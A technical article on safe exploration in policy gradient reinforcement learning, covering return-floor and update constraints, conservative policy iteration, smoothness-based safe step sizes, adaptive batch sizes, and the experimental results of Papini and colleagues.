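# Safe exploration in policy gradient reinforcement learning with return constraints

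## Policy gradients, exploration and limits on return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that change the agent's behaviour directly, in small steps meant to raise its average reward. To learn, the agent has to try actions whose results it does not know, and some of them turn out badly. Safe exploration means limiting the damage from these actions while the agent learns. In one version of the problem, the agent must explore as widely as possible without letting its expected total reward fall below a set minimum.

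The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (the joint angles of a robot arm, say) and takes an action $a_t$ (the torques on its motors). It receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of $T$ steps from a starting state is an episode, and the return of an episode $\tau$ is

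$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Expected return, $J(\pi)$, is the average of $R(\tau)$ over the episodes that the policy could produce.

### The policy gradient and its estimate

A policy gradient method uses a policy $\pi_\theta$ that depends smoothly on parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. It repeats the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the policy gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction in which the expected return $J(\theta)$ rises fastest.

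At first sight the agent cannot compute this direction, because $J$ depends on the unknown behaviour of the environment. Two steps remove the difficulty. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the whole episode. That probability is a product of terms for the starting state, the actions and the state changes. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the action terms contain $\theta$. The environment's own probabilities drop out:

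$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

Averaging over sampled episodes gives the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. In the form that Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) use in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, it reads

$$\widehat{\nabla} J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( R(\tau_i) - b \big) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i).$$

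Here $N$ is the number of episodes in the batch, and $a_t^i$ and $s_t^i$ are the action and state at step $t$ of episode $i$. The inner sum is the direction in parameter space that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely. The factor in front scales this direction, so actions from high-return episodes gain probability at the expense of the rest. Subtracting the control variate $b$ does not change the average of the estimate as long as $b$ does not depend on the actions, and a good choice of $b$ makes the estimate less noisy.

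### What random actions cost and what they buy

The estimator needs a policy that acts at random, since an agent that always takes the same action in a state never learns what the others would have earned. For continuous actions the common choice is a Gaussian policy. It computes a mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$ and adds noise:

$$a = \mu_\theta(s) + \sigma \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the exploration noise. For this policy the derivative of $\log \pi_\theta$ with respect to the mean is $(a - \mu)/\sigma^2$, which makes a small case easy to follow by hand. Take a task with one state and one step, $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 1$. The agent tries the action 0.5 and earns 3, then tries −0.4 and earns 0. The first episode contributes $(3-1) \times 0.5 = 1$ and the second $(0-1) \times (-0.4) = 0.4$. Both push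 the mean upward, one towards a good action and the other away from a bad one. The estimate is 0.7, and a step size of 0.1 moves the mean to 0.07.

For a finite set of actions, the counterpart is the softmax policy, which gives each action a score $f_\theta(s,a)$ and chooses it with probability proportional to $\exp(f_\theta(s,a)/\kappa)$, so every action has a nonzero probability. The temperature $\kappa$ has the same role as $\sigma$. With two actions scoring 2 and 0, the agent takes the lower-scoring one about 2% of the time at temperature 0.5, 12% at temperature 1 and 38% at temperature 4.

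The price of the noise is easiest to see when reward falls off with the square of the distance from an ideal action $a^*$. Expected reward is then $-(\mu - a^*)^2 - \sigma^2$, so the agent pays $\sigma^2$ for exploring even when its mean is exactly right. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, proved a general bound. Write $J_\sigma(\theta)$ for expected return with noise $\sigma$ and $J_0(\theta)$ for the same policy with the noise switched off. Then

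$$|J_\sigma(\theta) - J_0(\theta)| \le \Lambda \sqrt{d}\, \sigma,$$

where $d$ is the number of action dimensions and $\Lambda$ limits how fast return can change as the actions move. The bound runs in both directions, and noise can happen to help a badly placed mean. Near a good policy it mostly hurts. There is a lasting effect too: parameters that are optimal under noise need not be optimal once the noise is off. The shortfall is at most $2\Lambda\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, and Montenegro and colleagues constructed a case where it is at least $0.28\,\Lambda\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so the dependence on $\sigma$ is not just slack in the proof.

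One benefit of exploration noise is faster learning. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimate that is proportional to $1/(N\sigma^2)$, where $N$ is the number of episodes. Halving $\sigma$ therefore quadruples the number of episodes needed to keep the same bound.

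The other benefit of randomness is that it can help an agent escape poor solutions. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) examined a 5 × 5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another, using exact gradients to rule out sampling error. Around the policy that heads for the small reward, the gradient was negligible and none of the sampled directions improved return. Policies with lower return separated it from the better solution. Using more random policies and an objective that rewards randomness connected the two solutions along the line between them. So an agent that gives up some return by acting more randomly can reach a policy that a nearly deterministic agent would not find.

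Random exploration can fail to find distant rewards. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analysed a chain of states with the reward at the far end, where a randomly acting agent's chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the chain's length. The gradient there can be almost zero either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it hardly ever visits the good states, and the gradient's size alone does not distinguish the two. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) also warns that naive random exploration may not be enough to reach an optimal policy.

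A natural compromise is to start with a lot of noise and reduce it. Montenegro and colleagues (2025) analyze training in phases, with noise $\sigma_p = \sigma_{\max}(p+1)^{-y}$ in phase $p$ for some positive $y$. This method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best noise-free policy's expected return after a number of episodes that grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-5}$. The guarantee assumes that no local optimum is much worse than the best policy, which excludes the trap in the grid. It also applies only to the policy at the end of training and does not limit how far expected return may fall before then.

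### Four requirements on return

"Return must not fall too far" can mean at least four things. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ be the policies that the agent uses in turn.

An **update limit** restricts the loss from one policy to the next:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \ge C \quad \text{for every } k.$$

In *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*, Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020) call $C$ the requirement. Setting $C = 0$ requires monotonic improvement, and a negative $C$ permits a bounded loss.

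A **return floor** applies to every policy in absolute terms:

$$J(\pi_k) \ge J_{\min} \quad \text{for every } k.$$

A **cumulative condition** compares the running total with what a trusted policy $\pi_b$ would have earned. In the episodic form given by Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, with $\alpha$ the fraction the agent may lose,

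$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} J(\pi_l) \ge (1-\alpha)\, k\, J(\pi_b) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

A **final-policy limit** ignores training and asks only that $J(\pi_K) \ge J_{\min}$.

Suppose that the trusted policy has an expected return of 100 and that $C = -5$, $J_{\min} = 90$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The table shows four runs of four episodes. Each run starts from the trusted policy and uses a new policy in each episode.

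| Run | Expected return, episodes 1–4 | Update limit | Return floor | Cumulative condition | Final-policy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow slide | 100, 96, 92, 88 | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| Sharp dip | 100, 91, 95, 99 | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Spent savings | 100, 110, 75, 100 | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Late recovery | 100, 60, 80, 120 | fails | fails | fails | holds |

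Each requirement permits a different set of the four runs. The slow slide is the main risk with an update limit, because small permitted losses add up. *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2022) addresses this by letting the requirement vary, with $C_k = J_{\min} - J(\pi_k)$. With a floor of 90 and an expected return of 92, the next update may lose at most 2, which rules out the drop to 88. Requiring monotonic improvement also keeps the return above a floor, provided the first policy is above it. The paper describes an intermediate option, the milestone constraint, under which no new policy may fall below a set fraction of the best expected return so far. A fraction of 0.9 would also stop the slide before 88.

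The run with spent savings works because the cumulative condition counts returns from earlier episodes. After two episodes the total is 210 against a required 180, so the third policy could return as little as 60. Learning under this kind of condition is usually called conservative exploration, and many algorithms for it build up a surplus with the trusted policy, then use it to offset low returns from experiments. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* that a surplus doesn't help when every episode must meet the floor. They also argue that a per-episode floor is the more practical requirement where an episode is a physical event. For example, a robot learning to walk should not damage itself in any episode, however well the earlier ones went.

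If the floor equals $(1-\alpha)J(\pi_b)$, as it does in the table, meeting it also satisfies the cumulative condition and the final-policy limit, but satisfying those two does not guarantee that the floor is met. The factor $1-\alpha$ permits a lower return only when $J(\pi_b)$ is positive. If the trusted policy has an expected return of −100, a 10% allowance would require at least −90, which is better than the trusted policy itself. Garcelon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming non-negative rewards.

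All four formulas concern expected return. Garcelon and colleagues considered a condition on the rewards actually collected but rejected it because even an optimal policy can violate it through bad luck. Allowing for bad luck would require slack that grows with the square root of the number of steps. The agent never observes $J$ and has to estimate it, so the guarantees hold only with high probability. Li and colleagues require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the floor holds in every episode of the run.

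Papini and colleagues associate the weakest requirement, a limit on the final policy alone, with training in a simulator, where it suffices because a bad intermediate policy breaks nothing. Without a reliable simulator, the agent has to learn on the real machine, so every intermediate policy matters.

### A return floor as a cost limit

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a more general framework, the constrained Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary decision process with extra cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$. Each cost has the same form as a reward, and its expected discounted total is

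$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The problem is to maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i$ for every $i$. A policy is feasible if it meets all the limits. The limits apply to averages over whole episodes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from instantaneous constraints, such as a maximum motor torque, which must hold at each time step.

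A return floor is the special case with a single cost equal to minus the reward. Put $c = -r$ and $d = -J_{\min}$, with the same discount factor. Then $J_c(\pi) = -J(\pi)$, and

$$J_c(\pi) \le d \iff -J(\pi) \le -J_{\min} \iff J(\pi) \ge J_{\min}.$$

If cost is defined as negative return, a return floor of 90 becomes a cost limit of −90. A policy with an expected return of 95 has an expected cost of −95, so it satisfies the limit by a margin of 5. Any algorithm that accepts general costs can therefore enforce a return floor.

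The translation does not specify when the limit applies. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes conservative exploration, which constrains the learning algorithm, from a constrained decision process, which constrains the optimal policy. Li and colleagues treat conservative exploration as a specific case of the constrained process. The two views are compatible if the cost limit applies to every policy the agent uses. Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm to come close to this, while other algorithms only eventually converge to a feasible policy.

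When the objective is return alone, a floor on return does not change the optimal policy. If any policy meets the floor, the one with the highest return does too, so the constraint can matter only during learning or for a learner stuck at a poor local optimum. The floor can change the solution when the objective also includes something else, such as an exploration bonus. Suppose expected return is $100 - 4\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the exploration noise, and the agent also receives a bonus of $8\sigma$. The sum is largest at $\sigma = 1$, where expected return is 96. In a task where noise reduces return less, with expected return $100 - \sigma^2$, the same bonus raises the best $\sigma$ to 4 and lowers expected return to 84. A designer who does not know in advance how noise affects return cannot tell which bonus is safe. Papini and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the weight on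 bonuses for random behaviour. A floor lets the designer state the acceptable loss directly. A floor of 90 limits $\sigma$ to about 1.6 in the first task and 3.2 in the second.

Treating such a floor as a safety limit also assumes that the reward captures every relevant harm. Papini and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and assume nothing else about the nature of the damage. Each kind of harm must then carry a penalty large enough that no policy can cause serious harm, recover the lost reward elsewhere and still keep its return above $J_{\min}$. Otherwise, the floor protects performance but may not protect anything else.

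## How large an update can be without losing too much return

The agent has to estimate how much return an update could lose from episodes of the current policy, because running the new policy to check would already expose the agent to that loss. The usual approach is to take the expected gain from the update, subtract a penalty that grows with the update's size, and accept the update only if the result is at least the requirement $C$.

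### Judging a new policy from the old policy's data

Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The difference $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that people now call the performance difference lemma:

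$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi'$ visits state $s$, scaled to sum to one. The proof adds and subtracts $V_\pi(s_t)$ at each step of an episode under $\pi'$. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state, averages to the advantage of the action taken. The remaining values cancel except for $V_\pi(s_0)$, which averages to $J(\pi)$. If the new policy's actions have an average advantage of 0.02 and $\gamma = 0.9$, expected return rises by 0.2.

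The lemma is exact, but its average is over the states that the *new* policy visits, and the agent only has data on the states that the old one visits. Averaging over the old policy's states instead gives a surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's return from the old policy's data. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, the old policy's values predict the new policy's performance well when the two policies reach similar states, as similar policies do. For example, a robot that has always stayed in the middle of a corridor has little data about the stairs at the end, and a large update could send it there.

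Kakade and Langford turned this into an algorithm, conservative policy iteration. Its predecessor, greedy policy iteration, estimates the values of all actions and then switches outright to the policy that picks the best-looking one. With value estimates that are wrong by at most $e$, the switch can lower the value of a state by up to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 18 times the error at $\gamma = 0.9$. Conservative policy iteration makes a partial switch:

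$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\,\pi + \beta\,\pi'.$$

At each step the agent follows the candidate $\pi'$ with probability $\beta$ and the old policy otherwise. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the candidate's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, and $A_{\max}$ the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any single state. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\beta\gamma A_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\beta)}\right).$$

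The penalty accounts for the chance that the agent has already followed the candidate policy. Until it first does so, its states have the same distribution as under the old policy. By step $t$, it has followed the candidate at least once with probability $1-(1-\beta)^t$, and the proof uses a worst-case bound from then on. A small $\beta$ keeps this probability low for most of the steps that contribute much to the return.

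Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and returns are multiplied by $1-\gamma$, as in Kakade and Langford, so that they also lie between 0 and 1. With $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$ and $A_{\max} = 0.2$, the bound guarantees an improvement only for $\beta$ below about 0.037. The largest guaranteed improvement is 0.008, at $\beta \approx 0.017$. An agent that doesn't know $A_{\max}$ can use the cruder rule $\beta = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(4 r_{\max})$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This gives $\beta = 0.0025$, so the agent follows the new policy for only about one action in 400, even though that policy looks clearly better.

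Conservative policy iteration improves the average return from a *restart distribution*, a spread-out set of states in which the agent can begin at will. Kakade and Langford wanted this because improving a policy in states it rarely reaches hardly changes its return from the ordinary starting states. They note that an update cannot in general improve both kinds of return. The ordinary return could therefore fall below a required floor even when the algorithm is working as designed. A physical machine may also have no way of starting in arbitrary states.

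They also criticized policy gradients. Sufficiently small gradient steps never lower the return, but they can still leave it on a plateau. In their two-state example, improving the policy in the first state made visits to the second rarer. The share of time spent in the second state fell from 20% to as little as $10^{-7}$, and the return stayed on a plateau for millions of steps.

### From mixing weights to step sizes

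A policy gradient update doesn't mix policies, but its step size $\eta$ has much the same role as $\beta$. In 2013 Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, in *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods*, derived a bound for Gaussian policies whose mean action is a weighted sum of state features. For an update along the exact gradient, a simplified form is

$$J(\theta') - J(\theta) \ge \eta \|\nabla J\|_2^2 - \eta^2\, \frac{r_{\max} M^2 \|\nabla J\|_1^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} + \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

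where $M$ limits the size of the features, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the volume of the action space, $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of its absolute entries. The gain grows with $\eta$ and the penalty with $\eta^2$, so any small enough step is safe and simple algebra gives the best one.

They tested a tighter version on a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the agent pushes a variable towards zero while spending little effort. With exact gradients, $\gamma = 0.95$ and noise $\sigma = 1$, their adaptive step size took 3,279 updates to come close to the best policy, while a constant step of $10^{-4}$ took 499. At $\sigma = 1.25$, the same constant step made the parameter diverge, but the adaptive step came close to the best policy in 1,838 updates. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the adaptive step took 24,106. The method removed the tuning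 and the risk of divergence, but it could take many more updates than a constant step, and the number rose steeply as the noise fell.

The bound has an awkward feature, the volume $|\mathcal{A}|$. A Gaussian policy can in principle choose any real number, so the volume is infinite unless the designer cuts the action range off somewhere. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* avoids the problem by bounding the curvature of $J$ directly. Papini and colleagues call a class of policies smoothing if three constants $\xi_1, \xi_2, \xi_3$ exist such that, in every state and for all parameters,

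$$\mathbb{E}_a\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\| \le \xi_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_a\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\|^2 \le \xi_2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_a\|\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\| \le \xi_3.$$

The first two conditions limit how fast the log-probability of an action changes as the parameters move, on average over the policy's actions. The third limits how fast that rate changes. Because the conditions limit only averages, a Gaussian policy can satisfy them even though the rate is unbounded for very unlikely actions.

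The matrix of second derivatives of $J$ contains only these quantities, the action values $Q$, and the gradients of $Q$. Action values cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, where $r_{\max}$ is now the largest absolute reward, and their gradients have a similar bound. Adding up the worst cases gives the smoothness constant

$$L = \frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{2\gamma\xi_1^2}{1-\gamma} + \xi_2 + \xi_3\right).$$

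If the gradient cannot change faster than $L$, then $J$ cannot bend away from its tangent by more than a parabola. For any change $\Delta$ in the parameters,

$$J(\theta + \Delta) - J(\theta) \ge \langle \Delta, \nabla J(\theta)\rangle - \frac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

This requires nothing of the environment except bounded rewards. Put $\Delta = \eta\nabla J(\theta)$ and write $g$ for the length of the gradient. The guaranteed change is then

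$$g^2\left(\eta - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\right).$$

It is largest at $\eta = 1/L$, where it equals $g^2/(2L)$, and it falls back to zero at $\eta = 2/L$. To find the largest step that meets a requirement $C$, set the expression equal to $C$ and take the larger root of the quadratic:

$$\eta_{\max} = \frac{1}{L}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 - \frac{2LC}{g^2}}\right), \qquad \text{provided } C \le \frac{g^2}{2L}.$$

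Monotonic improvement ($C = 0$) permits steps up to $2/L$, and a negative $C$ permits longer ones. A positive $C$ requires a minimum gain, so it also rules out very short steps. If $C$ exceeds $g^2/(2L)$, the bound cannot certify any step.

A permitted loss matters most where the gradient is small. The parameters move a distance of $\eta_{\max}\, g$, which for negative $C$ is at least $\sqrt{2|C|/L}$, however flat the surface. An agent limited to $C = 0$ can move at most $2g/L$, so it barely moves on a plateau.

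### Less exploration noise, shorter steps

For a Gaussian policy with a linear mean and features of length at most $M$, the constants are $\xi_1 = 2M/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ and $\xi_2 = \xi_3 = M^2/\sigma^2$. Substituting them gives

$$L = \frac{2M^2 r_{\max}}{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(1 + \frac{2\gamma}{\pi(1-\gamma)}\right),$$

with $\pi$ here the number 3.14. The preprint and the journal article that Papini and colleagues published in 2022 agree on this formula. Both also report a smaller constant by Yuan, Gower and Lazaric, $r_{\max}(\xi_2+\xi_3)/(1-\gamma)^2$, which drops the term with the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

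With $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum reward of 1 and $M = 1$, the first formula is about $1{,}346/\sigma^2$ and the second is $200/\sigma^2$. The softmax row uses the corresponding formulas for a policy with linear scores.

| Policy | $L$, original | Step $1/L$ | $L$, improved | Step $1/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 1$ | 1,346 | 0.00074 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 5,384 | 0.00019 | 800 | 0.00125 |
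| Gaussian, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 134,592 | 0.0000074 | 20,000 | 0.00005 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 7,800 | 0.00013 | 600 | 0.0017 |

Halving the noise cuts the step size to a quarter. The horizon matters even more. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 1$, the original constant is about 1.28 million, compared with 20,000 for the improved one.

Allowing some loss of return makes the largest permitted step less sensitive to $\sigma$. With the original constant, $\sigma = 1$ and a gradient of length 5, the step $1/L$ guarantees a gain of only 0.009, and monotonic improvement permits a step of at most 0.0015. Allowing a loss of 0.1 raises this maximum to 0.0033. Halving $\sigma$ to 0.5, with the same gradient and allowance, reduces the maximum to 0.0014. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.3, while $1/L$ falls by a factor of 4. When the allowance is large compared with $g^2/L$, the largest step shrinks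 roughly in proportion to $\sigma$.

The $1/\sigma^2$ factor arises because a narrow policy is sensitive to its mean. Moving the mean by 0.1 barely changes which actions a policy with $\sigma = 1$ will take, but at $\sigma = 0.1$ it is a shift of a full standard deviation. Whether return changes as sharply as the policy does depends on the reward. If a one-step task pays $+1$ for any action above zero and $-1$ for any other, expected return is a smoothed step as a function of the mean, and its slope changes at a rate of up to $0.48/\sigma^2$. If the reward is instead minus the squared distance from an ideal action, the slope changes at a rate of 2 for every $\sigma$. For one-step tasks with rewards of size at most 1, the general formula gives $2/\sigma^2$, which is about four times too large for the first reward. For the second, the formula wrongly grows as $\sigma$ shrinks, but an agent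 that knows only the maximum reward cannot tell which of the two it faces.

Reducing the exploration noise $\sigma$ during training lowers the return lost to random actions, but it also shrinks the safe step size and makes the gradient estimate noisier. An agent could instead use a meta-gradient on $\sigma$ to adjust the noise during learning, taking these effects into account.

### When the agent has only an estimate of the gradient

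So far the update has used the exact gradient. With an estimate $\hat g$ from $N$ episodes, the guarantee can hold only with high probability. Suppose that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is within $e_\delta/\sqrt{N}$ of the true gradient. Then the inner product of $\hat g$ with the true gradient is at least $\|\hat g\|^2 - \|\hat g\|\, e_\delta/\sqrt{N}$, and with the same probability the update $\theta' = \theta + \eta \hat g$ satisfies

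$$J(\theta') - J(\theta) \ge \eta\|\hat g\|\left(\|\hat g\| - \frac{e_\delta}{\sqrt N}\right) - \frac{\eta^2 L}{2}\|\hat g\|^2.$$

When the gradient estimate $\hat g$ is longer than its error limit $e_\delta/\sqrt{N}$, the best step size is $\frac{1}{L}\left(1 - \frac{e_\delta}{\sqrt{N}\,\|\hat g\|}\right)$, which is $1/L$ reduced to account for the error. If the estimate is only as long as its error limit, the step size is zero and learning stops.

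In the 2013 experiments by Pirotta and colleagues, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 1$, the policy parameter started at 0 and its best value was about −0.59. With 10,000 episodes per gradient estimate, the step size for the REINFORCE estimator reached zero after 822 updates, when the parameter was only at −0.003. A lower-variance estimator with 500,000 episodes per estimate moved the parameter to −0.456 after 83,983 updates, still well short of the best value. Papini and colleagues also point out that the 2013 theorem doesn't quite cover the algorithm, because its bound uses the estimated gradient while its update rule uses the exact one. They regard their own theorem as the first rigorous guarantee for updates that follow an estimated gradient.

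Fixing the batch size in advance is wasteful, since early updates with steep gradients need few episodes and late ones need many. In 2017 Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients*, proposed choosing step and batch together to maximise the guaranteed improvement *per episode*. The 2022 version of the calculation is short. Let $x = e_\delta/(\sqrt N\|\hat g\|)$ be the relative error. With the best step, the guaranteed gain is $(1-x)^2\|\hat g\|^2/(2L)$, and the number of episodes is proportional to $1/x^2$. Gain per episode is therefore proportional to $x^2(1-x)^2$, which peaks at $x = 1/2$. The agent should collect episodes until the error limit is half the length of the estimate:

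$$\eta = \frac{1}{2L}, \qquad N = \frac{4 e_\delta^2}{\|\hat g\|^2}, \qquad J(\theta') - J(\theta) \ge \frac{\|\hat g\|^2}{8L}.$$

The step size is constant, and only the batch size $N$ is adjusted for safety. $N$ depends on an estimate that the agent doesn't have until it has collected the batch, so the resulting algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient, adds episodes one at a time, or in small groups, and recomputes the condition after each addition. Each check adds another chance that an unrepresentative sample will wrongly satisfy the condition, so check $i$ gets a failure probability of $\delta_k/(i(i+1))$, and these sum to $\delta_k$ for update $k$. With $\delta_k = \delta/(k(k+1))$, the probability that no update lowers expected return is at least $1-\delta$ for a run of any length.

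The required batches are large. For a Gaussian policy with one parameter, $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and episodes of 10 steps, $e_\delta$ is about 990 at $\delta = 0.05$, even with a lower-variance estimator than REINFORCE. A gradient estimate with norm 10 then requires about 39,000 episodes, and one with norm 5 about 157,000, before any allowance for repeated checks. As the policy approaches an optimum, the gradient tends to zero, so the required batch size grows without limit.

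When a loss is permitted, the relaxed algorithm of Papini and colleagues keeps the step at $1/L$ but stops sampling earlier, as soon as the error limit is at most $\|\hat g\|/2 - LC/\|\hat g\|$. With $L = 200$, an estimate of length 5 and a permitted loss of 0.1 ($C = -0.1$), the tolerable error rises from 2.5 to 6.5, which cuts the number of episodes by a factor of nearly 7. At 6.5 the error can exceed the estimate, so the update may well point the wrong way, but the step is short enough that the return falls by no more than 0.1.

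When $C$ varies to enforce a return floor, the agent also has to estimate the current policy's expected return. An overestimate would permit too large a loss, so the algorithm uses a lower confidence limit on that return. For the milestone constraint, it also uses an upper confidence limit on the best return so far.

### What happened in the experiments

The 2017 paper first measured how often ordinary updates with a fixed step and batch raise expected return on a linear-quadratic regulator. These are the results at $\sigma = 1$, starting near the optimum and using a million episodes per setting:

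| Step size | 10,000 episodes per update | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 24% | 37% | 50% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100% | 27% | 46% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 100% | 99.9% | 39% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 100% | 100% | 86% |

With the smallest batch, most settings did no better than chance. More data did not help when the step was too long, and at $10^{-3}$ it made the results worse, perhaps because an accurate gradient overshoots more consistently. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.5 reduced the bottom-right figure from 86% to 58%, as expected if less exploration makes the gradient estimate noisier.

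The adaptive method then ran for 30 million episodes with several statistical bounds and failure probabilities $\delta$. No update lowered expected return, even at $\delta = 0.95$, where the guarantee would allow 95% of updates to fail. Papini and colleagues concluded that users can set $\delta$ high to learn faster. With one of the bounds, Chebyshev's inequality, raising $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.95 improved average return over training from −11.8 to −10.6. The advice may be sensible, but a designer who follows it is relying on the bound being loose rather than on the stated probability.

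In 2022 the same group compared Safe Policy Gradient with the 2017 method on a similar regulator, over 10 million episodes and five runs, with $\delta = 0.05$ and the improved constant $L$ of about 200. Both methods improved monotonically. Safe Policy Gradient converged faster, mostly because its step was more than 100 times larger in most updates. Doubling the step to $1/L$ sped up early learning, but the original $1/(2L)$ reached a higher return in the end. The calculation of $L$ assumed a maximum reward magnitude of 1, but the reward combines the squares of a state and an action that both lie between −1 and 1, so its magnitude can reach 2. The correct value of $L$ is therefore apparently 400. The return still never fell, which further suggests that the theoretical limit on step size is stricter than necessary.

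The other test was cart-pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Papini and colleagues used a softmax policy and the milestone constraint, with permitted losses of 10%, 20% and 40% from the best return so far. Looser limits gave faster learning, and with the 10% limit the return never fell below the threshold. But ordinary policy gradient with the same step size and a fixed batch of 100 episodes learned even faster, also without serious dips. The short step alone was enough to prevent them on this task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the adaptive batches prevent harm.

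### Where the caution comes from, and attempts to reduce it

Much of the slack comes from $L$, which has to hold for every state, every parameter value and every environment with the same maximum reward, including environments where the return changes much more sharply than in the real task. The derivation also bounds each term separately, as if every state had the largest possible action value and no terms cancelled. The agent has to use this worst-case value even where the return changes gradually.

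The statistical bounds make updates more conservative still. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound the error of an average, requires the range of a single gradient sample. The theoretical range includes combinations of state, action and reward that never occur together. In the 2017 experiments, replacing it with the observed range improved average return from −11.9 to −9.9 at $\delta = 0.95$. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the measured variance, reached −10.2 with the theoretical range and −9.7 with the observed one. Using the observed range is less rigorous because later samples may fall outside it.

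Later work has tightened some of these bounds. For a Gaussian policy, the constant of Yuan, Gower and Lazaric lengthens the safe step by a factor of 6.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 64 at $\gamma = 0.99$, without weakening the guarantee. For softmax policies, Papini and colleagues use a version of Bernstein's inequality that gives the same guarantee with smaller batches. It doesn't apply to Gaussian policies, because their gradient samples have no upper limit. Estimators with lower variance would also help. Trust-region methods instead limit how far the new policy may differ from the old one and approximate the parts of the bound that can't be computed. They often work well in practice, but they give up the strict guarantee for each update.

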